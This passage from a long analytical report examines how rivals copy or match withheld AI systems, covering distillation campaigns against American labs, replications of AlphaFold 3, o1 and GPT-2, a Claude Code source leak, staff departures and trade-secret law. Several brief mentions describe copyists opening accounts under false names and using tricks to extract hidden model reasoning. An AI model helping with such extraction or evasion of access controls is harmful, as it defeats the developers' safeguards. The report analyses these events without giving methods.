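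The accused companies have said little publicly. Neither DeepSeek and its parent company, asked about OpenAI's memo, nor Alibaba, asked about Anthropic's letter, immediately responded to Reuters. China's embassy called the White House's charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In July the Chinese commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported. By September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the dispute reveals American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

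The ministry has a point that distillation is common. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. He also quotes Elon Musk, who testified in a trial against OpenAI that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. But using a model that its developer gave away is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names. Lambert objects to the means of access, such as false identities and tricks to extract hidden reasoning, and would prefer to call this jailbreaking or abuse.

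### How much copying explains

Lambert made the most widely used estimate of how much data the copyists collected. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. His own team had used about 20 billion tokens to teach its Olmo 3 model by imitation. He thought ten times as much would be reasonable, so the two companies had enough to improve their models noticeably. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

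He still doubted that distillation was crucial to what these companies could do. Training on answers from a new teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse, and working out how to use those answers is a research problem. The best models also need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the student model must generate its own attempts. Those attempts use most of the computing power, and another company's model cannot supply them.

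CNAS used the same estimate to argue that copying matters a great deal. It wrote that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for the imitation stage of R1. A third of the total is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as many, which is closer to one order of magnitude. Dividing by three is also misleading, because DeepSeek's share was far smaller than a third. By Lambert's method, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for R1. As CNAS says, however, the detected exchanges may be only a fraction of the real number.

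CNAS also argued that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for capable companies in a fierce market to keep copying if it were not worthwhile. This shows that the companies expected some benefit, but the benefit need not have been large. At $15 per million tokens, the list price for output from Claude Sonnet 4.5, all the tokens in Lambert's estimate would cost about $2 million to $6 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could sensibly pay that for a modest improvement.

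In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) goes further than Lambert, arguing that training on other models' outputs mainly gets reinforcement learning started and that the large gains come afterwards, from the student model's own practice. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on such outputs. American labs pay experts to write out solutions, and Beren thinks Chinese companies could do the same if they lost access to American models, but that they copy because it is much cheaper and easier than managing people. Beren also points to DeepSeek's success with reinforcement learning alone.

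Beren says the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning are varied practice tasks and reliable ways of checking answers, which each developer has to build itself. Anthropic's report partly contradicts this, since it describes copyists using Claude to grade answers and create tasks. CNAS makes the same argument, noting that any model can check simple arithmetic, but it takes a very capable one to judge whether a program still works properly after being translated into another programming language. If copyists get good grading and tasks this way, distillation helps with reinforcement learning, the stage that Beren and Lambert consider most important. The published figures do not show how often this happened. Lambert thought it very unlikely that DeepSeek had connected Claude to a live training run, because its access was spread over so many accounts.

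Measuring the effect of the copied data directly would require training the same model with and without it. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't isolate the effect of copying either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which might mean that those skills are easiest to copy or that Chinese companies worked hardest on them. SCSP also warns that a narrowing gap between the models does not show that distillation is the cause.

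Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, took a more moderate view in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, and that this clearly helped them. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they were so close behind American companies, and warned against assuming that Chinese advances come only from theft. Her view seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far.

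Better evidence may come from watching what happens when copyists lose access to the models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as sellers get better at detecting distillation. If distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' work, they should fall behind once they lose access, but if Beren is right, they should hardly slow down. This test would be imperfect because, as Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today*, the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. A company that lost access to Claude could use one of them instead, and outsiders might not be able to tell which it had used.

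### What the copyists did not get

As far as is publicly known, none of these campaigns obtained a model's weights, its training code or an unreleased model. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot steal an entire model, because a thief would need the file of weights, which for a leading model is probably several terabytes. American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights, but CNAS warns that distillation makes this protection irrelevant because it doesn't require access to them.

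In *The distillation panic*, Lambert relays the investor Kevin Xu's suggestion that copying may help the American labs in the long run, because rivals that depend on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Lambert thinks it unlikely but possible that a distilled model will surpass the model it was distilled from, and notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from Opus.

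The identifiable commercial models on the agencies' lists were all on public sale at some point, even if some of the dates are wrong. Anthropic's letter about Alibaba mentions the more advanced Mythos Preview only as a model whose capabilities China could reach sooner with the help of distillation. A rival can't collect a model's answers until the model, or an application built on it, goes on sale, though MiniMax then needed at most a day. A lab that keeps a model internal for six months therefore delays this kind of copying by about six months, during which rivals can keep distilling older models and doing their own research.

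Once one rival has a good copy, others may be able to copy that instead of the original. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax have published the weights of major models, and CNAS notes that other Chinese developers can distil those freely. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

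## Cases in which outsiders rebuilt or matched a withheld system

The copying campaigns leave it unclear whether the copyists needed the data they took. Cases in which outsiders matched a withheld system help answer this, because they often show what the outsiders had to work with. Some outsiders had a published method, some could study the finished product, and some knew little more than that such a system could be built.

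### AlphaFold 3 and its replicas

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with the molecules that attach to it, including potential drugs. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery spin-off, described the system in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code and weights. Other scientists could use it only through a free website. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported that the site allowed ten predictions a day. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reported that the site also blocked predictions involving potential drugs. Isomorphic was using the system for that work.

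The *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3 came with pseudocode, a readable outline of the program that computers can't run. A group of scientists complained that turning it into working code would take "months of effort", and that estimate was about right. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the paper. Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), followed in November, and the Chinese company ByteDance described its version, Protenix, in January 2025. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues reported that Boltz-1 was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, and they published its weights, training code and data under terms that allowed commercial use.

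By then DeepMind had yielded to the complaint, which more than 500 people signed within days, and promised to release the model within six months. Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* records that the release came on 11 November 2024, for academic use only. Boltz-1 came out the following week, too soon for its developers to have built it from the released code. They had worked from the published description and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures measured in the laboratory. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 mainly on the same archive, so the MIT team lacked only the code and weights, which it could produce with some months of work and enough chips.

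The replicas were better at some tasks than others. Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI* says that models of this kind came close to matching AlphaFold 3 overall. But Isomorphic Labs (2026) tested its newer system on antibodies, which are hard to predict and commercially valuable, and found that it made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. AlphaFold 3 therefore made more than eight times as many as Boltz-2, a gap that average scores alone would not show.

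Open models passed AlphaFold 3 on antibodies only in 2026, about two years after its paper came out. *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports test results from Tamarind Bio, which sells access to such models. On one set of 172 antibody interfaces, AlphaFold 3's published success rate was 47.9%, while three open models scored between 67.1% and 76.1%. On a harder set the margins shrank, and Protenix-v2 scored below AlphaFold 3, at 58.2% to 60.9%. Tamarind Bio also says that independent testing did not support many earlier claims to have matched AlphaFold 3.

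### A drug-design engine with an undisclosed method

AlphaFold 3 is a weak test of secrecy, because its developers published most of the method. Isomorphic disclosed far less about its newer system, IsoDDE, a drug design engine announced in February 2026. The 27-page technical report is nearly all results. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who builds open versions of AlphaFold at Columbia University, told Scientific American that IsoDDE was a major advance and that "we know nothing of the details". IsoDDE is also the closest example of withholding a platform while selling what it makes. Isomorphic uses it to design its own drugs and to work on drugs with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis.

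Isomorphic Labs reports that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest part of a test with unfamiliar proteins and drug-like molecules. It was also more accurate than slow physics calculations at predicting how strongly a molecule would bind to a protein, and it found places on a protein where a drug might attach.

Five months later, Aureka AI Research released an open model, OpenDDE, named after Isomorphic's IsoDDE. The summary of *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) claims the same level of accuracy as IsoDDE at predicting structures, but the body of the paper describes "narrowing the gap" on antibodies and says a gap remains. The developers don't claim to match IsoDDE at placing drug molecules or predicting how strongly they bind. They trained the model with public data and about 414,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly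 $830,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Code and data that the Protenix and OpenFold3 teams had released while rebuilding AlphaFold 3 also made OpenDDE cheaper to build.

A second rival matched IsoDDE's scores for predicting binding strength in November 2026, nine months after the announcement. Genesis Molecular AI, a drug-discovery company, tested its private system, Ruby, on three of the benchmarks that Isomorphic had used. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured strength, where 1 would be perfect. *RUBY* (2026) reports 0.74 against IsoDDE's 0.73 on the first, 0.77 against 0.75 on the second and 0.86 against 0.85 on the third. Genesis took IsoDDE's figures from Isomorphic's report because it could not run the system, so leads this small do not show that Ruby is better. Ruby looks much more like independent work than a copy, because Genesis had released its own structure model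 before Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, and it trained Ruby on several million public measurements together with private ones.

*STORM* (2026), a paper on a competing method, omits a comparison with Isomorphic's system because Isomorphic has not disclosed its training data, so a difference in scores could come from the data rather than the method. The same problem applies to claims that a rival has caught up. Isomorphic's secrecy has made it hard for anyone, including its prospective partners, to tell who is ahead.

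Scientists disagree about whether private data explains the performance of Isomorphic's system. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that Isomorphic had been trying to get drug companies' private structures and nobody outside knew how much these had helped. Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz's developers, thought private data was not essential, because his own team was getting improvements from public data. But only about 2% of the public protein structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 are paired with molecules relevant to drugs, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Five drug companies have agreed to train OpenFold3 together on their private data without showing it to one another, so Isomorphic is not the only company that can get such data if it proves essential.

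Rivals have matched some of IsoDDE's February 2026 capabilities, but Isomorphic has kept working since. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said that February that the company already had other versions for its partners. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and said the engine remained proprietary. Its drugs had not yet entered clinical trials, so the products that are supposed to make the secrecy profitable are still years away. A nine-month lead is worth little to a company whose product takes a decade to reach patients, unless it can keep renewing the lead or patent the molecules it finds in the meantime.

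### AlphaEvolve and the parts that anyone can rent

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve computer programs, in May 2025. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve prompts a language model for changes, runs the changed programs, and keeps the best to use in later prompts. Google published a paper explaining this method but did not release the code.

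An open imitation, Asankhaya Sharma's OpenEvolve, appeared the same month as AlphaEvolve. One of AlphaEvolve's showcase problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. AlphaEvolve reached 2.635 and OpenEvolve 2.634. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, followed in September and CodeEvolve in October. CodeEvolve's developers could not run AlphaEvolve themselves, so they had to compare their system with AlphaEvolve's published scores (*CodeEvolve*, 2025).

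These projects were quick because most of the skill in such a system comes from the language model, and anyone can rent a good one. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds that much simpler ways of searching with a language model do about as well as code evolution, which would mean that Google was withholding the least valuable component.

The imitations did not reproduce what Google does with AlphaEvolve internally. Google reported that one program AlphaEvolve found recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity across its data centres, and that another cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. An outsider with OpenEvolve lacks the data centres and the evaluators that measure them, and the platform's value to Google came largely from these.

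DeepMind described its chess program AlphaZero in a 2017 paper but never released it. In early 2018, volunteers started rebuilding it from the paper as Leela Chess Zero, and ran the millions of practice games it needed on their own computers. Early versions were clearly weaker than AlphaZero, but in 2019 Leela won the best-known championship for chess programs.

### A hidden reasoning method and two quick matches

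OpenAI disclosed much less about o1 than DeepMind did about AlphaEvolve. When it released a preview in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that scores rose with more training and more thinking time. It showed a handful of complete reasoning traces and hid the rest. It did not publish the training problems, the rewards or the algorithm.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model two months later, then released R1, with its weights, in January 2025. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME contest problems, against 79.2% for the finished version of o1, and 71.5% of PhD-level science questions, against 75.7% for o1. Moonshot AI published a comparable model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1.

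DeepSeek already had most of what it needed to match OpenAI's o1. It had trained its own base model, V3, and had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 was released. American officials say DeepSeek also copied American models, but the method works without another model's outputs. An experimental version trained without worked examples improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME, a math competition.

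OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning had succeeded showed DeepSeek which method to pursue, but DeepSeek had to find a workable version by experiment, a pattern that Nelson and Winter described. Many had guessed that o1 explored branching lines of reasoning, as chess programs explore moves, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that it couldn't make them work well at scale.

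The four-month lag also depends on the starting date. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a promising maths project called Q*, which appears to have been a forerunner of o1. Counted from then, R1 was at least 14 months behind. For the first ten of those months, OpenAI sold nothing based on the method, which probably protected it better than hiding the traces did later.

### When the recipe was public and the skill was not

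In two older cases, people struggled to rebuild a system even though its method was mostly public. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a paper about it, but released only the smallest of the model's four versions because the company feared misuse. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later a founder of Conjecture, tried to rebuild the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights. He had the paper, the code for running the small model, web pages he had collected using OpenAI's method, and free computing time from Google.

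In June Leahy announced that he had succeeded and would release the model, but he decided against releasing it after talking to OpenAI and others. When he later measured its performance, it was worse than even the smallest GPT-2, which had about a twelfth as many weights. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* calls the result a partial replication and says Leahy overstated what he had achieved that year. His model had the right size and design and wrote plausible text, and only proper tests showed that something had gone wrong in training.

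Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University did better with much the same information. In August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement, they released a 1.5-billion-weight model that predicted text about as well as the original. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. Their advantage was that they could adapt code another group had already used to train a model of that size. This working example seems to have helped them in the way that contact with a successful builder helped Collins's laser laboratories.

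GPT-3 took longer to match. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and began selling access to the model that summer. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier, then at the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced how similar models spread. The South Korean company Naver announced a similar model a year after the GPT-3 paper, and AI21 Labs and DeepMind followed later in 2021. In May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper, Meta released OPT-175B, the first close replica whose weights outside researchers could get.

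Cottier found that most of these developers combined published research with their own improvements, and few set out to reproduce GPT-3 exactly. The main obstacles were the cost of computing power and a shortage of people who knew how to use it at that scale. Meta needed such people for its OPT-175B project because hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times in about two months, according to its published log. EleutherAI had been trying to build an open GPT-3 since 2020, but with donated chips it got only as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, which is about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

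Rivals took four months to match o1 and a year or more to match GPT-3, even though o1's method was mostly secret and GPT-3's was mostly public. They matched o1 faster because several companies had large clusters of chips and experienced staff by late 2024, while very few did in 2020.

### Two labs, one result

The clearest cases of developers reaching the same result independently involve models that nobody outside the company could query. Several happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models on famous mathematical problems. However, the two labs often heard about each other's progress, so how independent their results were depends on what each knew.

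The clearest record concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI said it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour. According to its account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the rumour turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. By 6 September OpenAI had a solution and had checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It then offered the pair a joint announcement that recognised their priority.

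OpenAI denied having seen the two mathematicians' work. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American (2026) that "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". Sam Altman said the two approaches appeared different once he could compare them, and admitted that rumours about Anthropic had prompted OpenAI's attempt. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the mathematicians had used OpenAI's products. The company said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

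If OpenAI's account is right, it took only the news that someone had probably succeeded, and did the rest in five days. It also needed a great deal of computing. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens its model wrote would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The concession about data points to a leak that a secretive developer might overlook, since a company that keeps its own platform private but does its research with a competitor's model is sending that competitor its questions.

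In October the two labs refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) notes that both companies announced their results on 26 October and told the journal *Science* that Lean had verified them. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dates its core algorithm to 16 October and says an internal Claude model found it without human input.

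Anthropic therefore had the main idea ten days before OpenAI published anything on the problem. Neither company can have copied a published proof from the other. The shared announcement date suggests that each knew by then that the other had a result. Neither has said publicly when it learned this, so a rumour may have prompted one of the efforts, as one did with Navier–Stokes. Even then, the second lab would have had to find its own proof.

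On 5 December the two labs published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding the methods and the names of the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the two found the same weaknesses. The labs describe the discoveries as separate but don't say whether either knew of the other's when it began looking.

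This case is discouraging for a developer that wants to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. Neither lab had sold the model involved or published the method, so the other had nothing to distil or reverse-engineer, yet both ended up with the capability. But the evidence covers only two of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, and it gives little indication of whether a small company or a criminal group could have done the same.

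A lab may already have a matching capability without knowing it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Anthropic staff then gave the problem to their own restricted model, Mythos, without needing to train anything new. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Mythos solved it too, often by a different route, although the mathematician Daniel Litt called one of its results "a bit worse".

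Renting out a model can make such coincidences more common among its customers. Scientific American describes two research teams that asked the same model the same question about quantum cryptography, using different workflows, and reached the same result almost simultaneously without copying each other.

### Rebuilding software from the finished program

In the mathematical cases, the rival had no product to examine. Hobbyists who rebuild video games have the whole product, because a game runs on the player's own machine, but they lack its source code. Source code is the readable text that programmers write, which a program called a compiler then turns into machine instructions.

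The most exacting projects write new source code for a game, compile it and compare the result with the original byte by byte. If the two match, the new code is correct. This used to take volunteer teams years. By October 2026 AI agents were doing much of the work, and 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reported that decomp.dev, a site that hosted such projects, was closing because AI had broken the community side of the hobby. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI because a program can check every attempt against the original. By then, AI had also written mostly functional clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs.

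The hobbyists who rebuild a game copy the application. They do not get the studio's design tools, discarded versions or programmers' notes, and they are hardly better able to make the sequel. The office clones are even further from the original, since a program can behave like Excel without sharing any of its code.

Customers who use an AI application over the internet have nothing to compare byte by byte, but they can see what the application does and ask an AI agent to build something that behaves the same way. For a product like Verbalize, whose value lay partly in being easy to use, the software around the model now takes much less work to imitate, so Conjecture's critics would have an even stronger case today than in 2023.

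Someone trying to recover a platform also has no equivalent of the byte-by-byte check. They can test a guess about a lab's training method only by training a model, which may cost millions of dollars, and a good score would not prove the guess was right.

### What the rebuilders relied on

| Withheld system | First close match | Time after announcement | Main materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Gokaslan and Cohen's model | 6 months | Paper, smaller model, another group's code |
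| GPT-3 | Naver's model | About 12 months | Paper, the company's own research |
| AlphaFold 3 | Chai-1, then Boltz-1 | 4 to 6 months | Detailed method, public data |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 | 4 months | A general hint, each company's own base model and methods |
| AlphaEvolve | OpenEvolve, on one showcase problem | Under 1 month | Outline of the method, rented models |
| IsoDDE | OpenDDE on antibodies (nearly), Ruby on binding strength | 5 and 9 months | Published scores, public data, earlier open models; private data for Ruby |
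| Navier–Stokes solution | OpenAI's solution | 5 days after OpenAI began | A rumour |

Hardly any of these rebuilders depended on the original system's outputs. They relied mainly on published research and public data, along with chips and staff they already had. Isomorphic disclosed almost nothing about IsoDDE, but rivals could still start from the AlphaFold 3 method, which Isomorphic had helped publish two years earlier and could no longer withdraw.

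Greater secrecy seems to have limited how much rivals could reproduce. Within months, the AlphaFold 3 replicas could do the same range of tasks as the original. Nine months after Isomorphic's announcement, two separate groups had each approached or reached one part of IsoDDE's performance, and neither OpenDDE nor Ruby was built to find unknown binding sites. This is only one comparison, and IsoDDE was a more ambitious system, but the result fits the theory that interlocking parts are harder to copy together than separately.

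The table also equates matching a score with matching a system, which favors the rebuilders because they chose the tests and had good reasons to announce success early. The weaknesses of Leahy's model and of Boltz-2's antibody predictions were found because somebody later ran harder tests.

### Secrets that held

This list is biased because it can include only systems that somebody publicly matched or tried to match. If 100 companies each kept a system secret and rivals matched 20 of those systems within a year, nearly all the case histories would come from the 20, and secrecy would look ineffective even though it had worked for the other 80. Failed attempts also tend to go unreported. Leahy's attempt is known mainly because he announced success before testing the model.

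Google's search engine is a withheld platform that stayed ahead for more than two decades. Its founders published the original idea for ranking pages in 1998, but the company has kept most of its later methods secret while answering billions of queries a day. Rivals could study as many results as they liked, and in 2011 Google accused Microsoft of doing so. Google had planted fake results for about 100 nonsense queries, and within weeks Microsoft's Bing showed the same results for a few of them. Microsoft replied that data on what people clicked was one of many signals it used.

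Whatever Bing gained from this, it did not catch up. A US court found in 2024 that Google still handled about 90% of American searches. The court also gave reasons besides secrecy for Google's lead. Google paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine, and its huge number of users gave it data on which results people chose, which it used to improve its rankings. A rival could query Google and see the results, but it could not see which results other users chose.

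The Medallion fund, which the American firm Renaissance Technologies runs almost entirely for its own staff, is better evidence that secrecy itself can prevent copying. Its computers have traded on patterns in prices since 1988. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts its average return over the next three decades at 66% a year before fees, and no competitor is known to have come close for so long. Renaissance sells neither the system nor its predictions. Outsiders see at most some anonymous trades and have no benchmark for testing guesses about how the fund chooses them.

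An AI developer that sells applications reveals more than Medallion does, and its rivals can measure their progress on public tests. It could come closer to Google's position if its products generated data that improved the platform and competitors couldn't collect that data themselves. A start-up with few users would get little of that data, however well it kept its secrets.

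## Leaks, departing staff, theft and the reach of the law

A developer whose products reveal nothing about its platform can still lose parts of it through departing staff, a careless upload or a break-in. Even the Medallion fund's methods were at risk from its own staff. In 2003 Renaissance, which runs the fund, sued two scientists who had left for Millennium, a rival hedge fund, accusing them of using its trading secrets there. The parties later settled.

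The loss from a leak depends on what gets out. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file, which takes about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Half a million lines of source code take up perhaps 20 megabytes, which the same connection can copy in under a fifth of a second.

| What gets out | How it travels | What the recipient still needs |
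|---|---|---|
| An idea, such as o1's use of reinforcement learning | A conversation or message | A base model, computers and people who can make the idea work |
| Source code | A small set of files | A model to run it with, or the data and computers to train one |
| Weights | A transfer of up to several terabytes | Computers to run the model, and know-how to train the next one |
| Know-how | A person who changes jobs | Colleagues and computers for that person to work with |

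### Staff who change employers

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Tom Brown, was the first-named author of the GPT-3 paper. As far as is publicly known, the founders took no files. If the employee's account of Anthropic's unreleased 2022 model is right, the company had caught up with ChatGPT little more than a year after it started. At that time Meta, a far richer company, was only just releasing its replica of GPT-3. The two companies differed in other ways, but the comparison fits what Collins found among laser builders.

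Staff often move between labs. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks employment records, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. That summer Meta hired more than a dozen researchers from its competitors, including people who had worked on o1. These figures don't measure what people told their new colleagues. A researcher's knowledge of a former employer's methods also goes out of date, probably within a year or two at the current pace.

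In many places an employer can slow this down with a non-compete clause, which bars someone from working for a competitor for a fixed time after leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, however, and California courts refuse to enforce such clauses against employees under a rule that dates from 1872. Since 2024, state law has treated the clauses as void even if the employee signed in another state.

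Non-competes seem to reduce job changes only modestly where courts enforce them. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it replaced its antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming reported in 2009 that inventors there then changed employers about 8% less often than inventors in states that still didn't enforce them.

Britain allows reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-competes of up to a year and paying them while they waited. Conjecture, which is based in London, could have done the same if it could afford the salaries. A year is a useful delay when rivals need only four months to match a system like o1, but the employee can join a rival afterwards.

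### What trade-secret law forbids

A Californian engineer may take skills to a new job but not the old employer's secrets. Under US law, information is a trade secret if it has value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue someone who acquires a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery, deception or breach of a duty of confidence, or who uses it knowing that another person obtained it that way. Under the Act, reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper.

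The law therefore protects a platform better than a product. A competitor can subscribe to a transcription service and work out how to build an equally good one without breaking trade-secret law, but if it has the service's private training code, it probably got it from someone who stole it or broke a promise to keep it secret. A competitor that develops the same training method independently, however, may use it freely. A patent could prevent that, but the platform's developer would have to publish the method to get one.

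Trade secret law covers secrets that people memorise as well as those they copy, but it is harder to prove that someone used a memorised one. California courts also won't block an employee from taking a new job merely because they could hardly avoid using what they know. Copying files leaves records, so most lawsuits are about downloads.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get secrets. A federal judge dismissed the case against OpenAI in June 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already had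 one chance to improve its complaint and did not get another. The complaint still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff.

The judge was ruling on whether xAI's allegations were sufficient, so no trial examined what happened to the files. The ruling does show that a developer needs evidence of what the rival knew or did, in addition to evidence that an employee left with secrets and joined the rival. The rival holds most of the evidence about its own knowledge and conduct. Mansfield's chemical companies had the same trouble finding out whether a foreign plant was using their process.

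Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee in September 2025, alleging that the employee had downloaded more than 100 documents about customers. Such documents might help a rival win contracts but would do little to help it build a model.

### Accidental releases

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published an update to Claude Code that accidentally included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program customers install to the readable code its programmers wrote. Anyone who downloaded the update could recover about 1,900 files with more than 500,000 lines of code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the update and said the mistake exposed no customer data or passwords.

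People posted copies on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. Anthropic demanded their removal under copyright law, but its first request led GitHub to take down thousands of legitimate projects too, and Anthropic withdrew most of it. Meanwhile, a developer named Sigrid Jin used AI agents to rewrite the program in another programming language, and the rewrite quickly became one of the most popular projects on GitHub. Others adapted the code to work with competitors' models. A rewrite less clearly infringes copyright than a copy does. Anthropic's position was also awkward because it had said Claude wrote most of Claude Code, and US copyright requires a human author.

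The code showed how Anthropic instructs the model, manages its memory during long tasks and decides when to ask the user's permission. It also contained unreleased features, such as an agent that keeps working in the background. One setting added fake tools to Claude Code's requests, apparently to mislead anyone recording the traffic to train a student model, and rivals could now look for this defence.

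All this was useful to companies building coding agents, but the leak did not include Claude's weights or the code and data used to train it. Anyone running the copied program still had to pay for Claude or use a different model. The leak exposed the software around the model, which is now the easiest part of an AI application for competitors to imitate.

Meta's leak three years earlier did include weights. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The largest model had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, so an ordinary home computer could store it. By mid-March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Meta asked websites to remove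 the files, but too many people already had copies. That July it released a successor, Llama 2, that almost anyone could download and use commercially.

The LLaMA files let people run and retrain the models but did not include the training data. By April 2023, a group led by the company Together had assembled a substitute of about 1.2 trillion tokens, using the description in Meta's paper. This would have been harder if Meta had kept its data sources secret, but people could still have run the leaked models.

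Meta lost control of LLaMA after giving the file to many outsiders, which a developer that sells only applications has no need to do. But giving a model to even a few customers can be risky. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said an early customer's employee had leaked a version of an older Mistral model. This supports Shevlane's doubts about putting protected models on customers' own hardware.

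### Theft and intrusion

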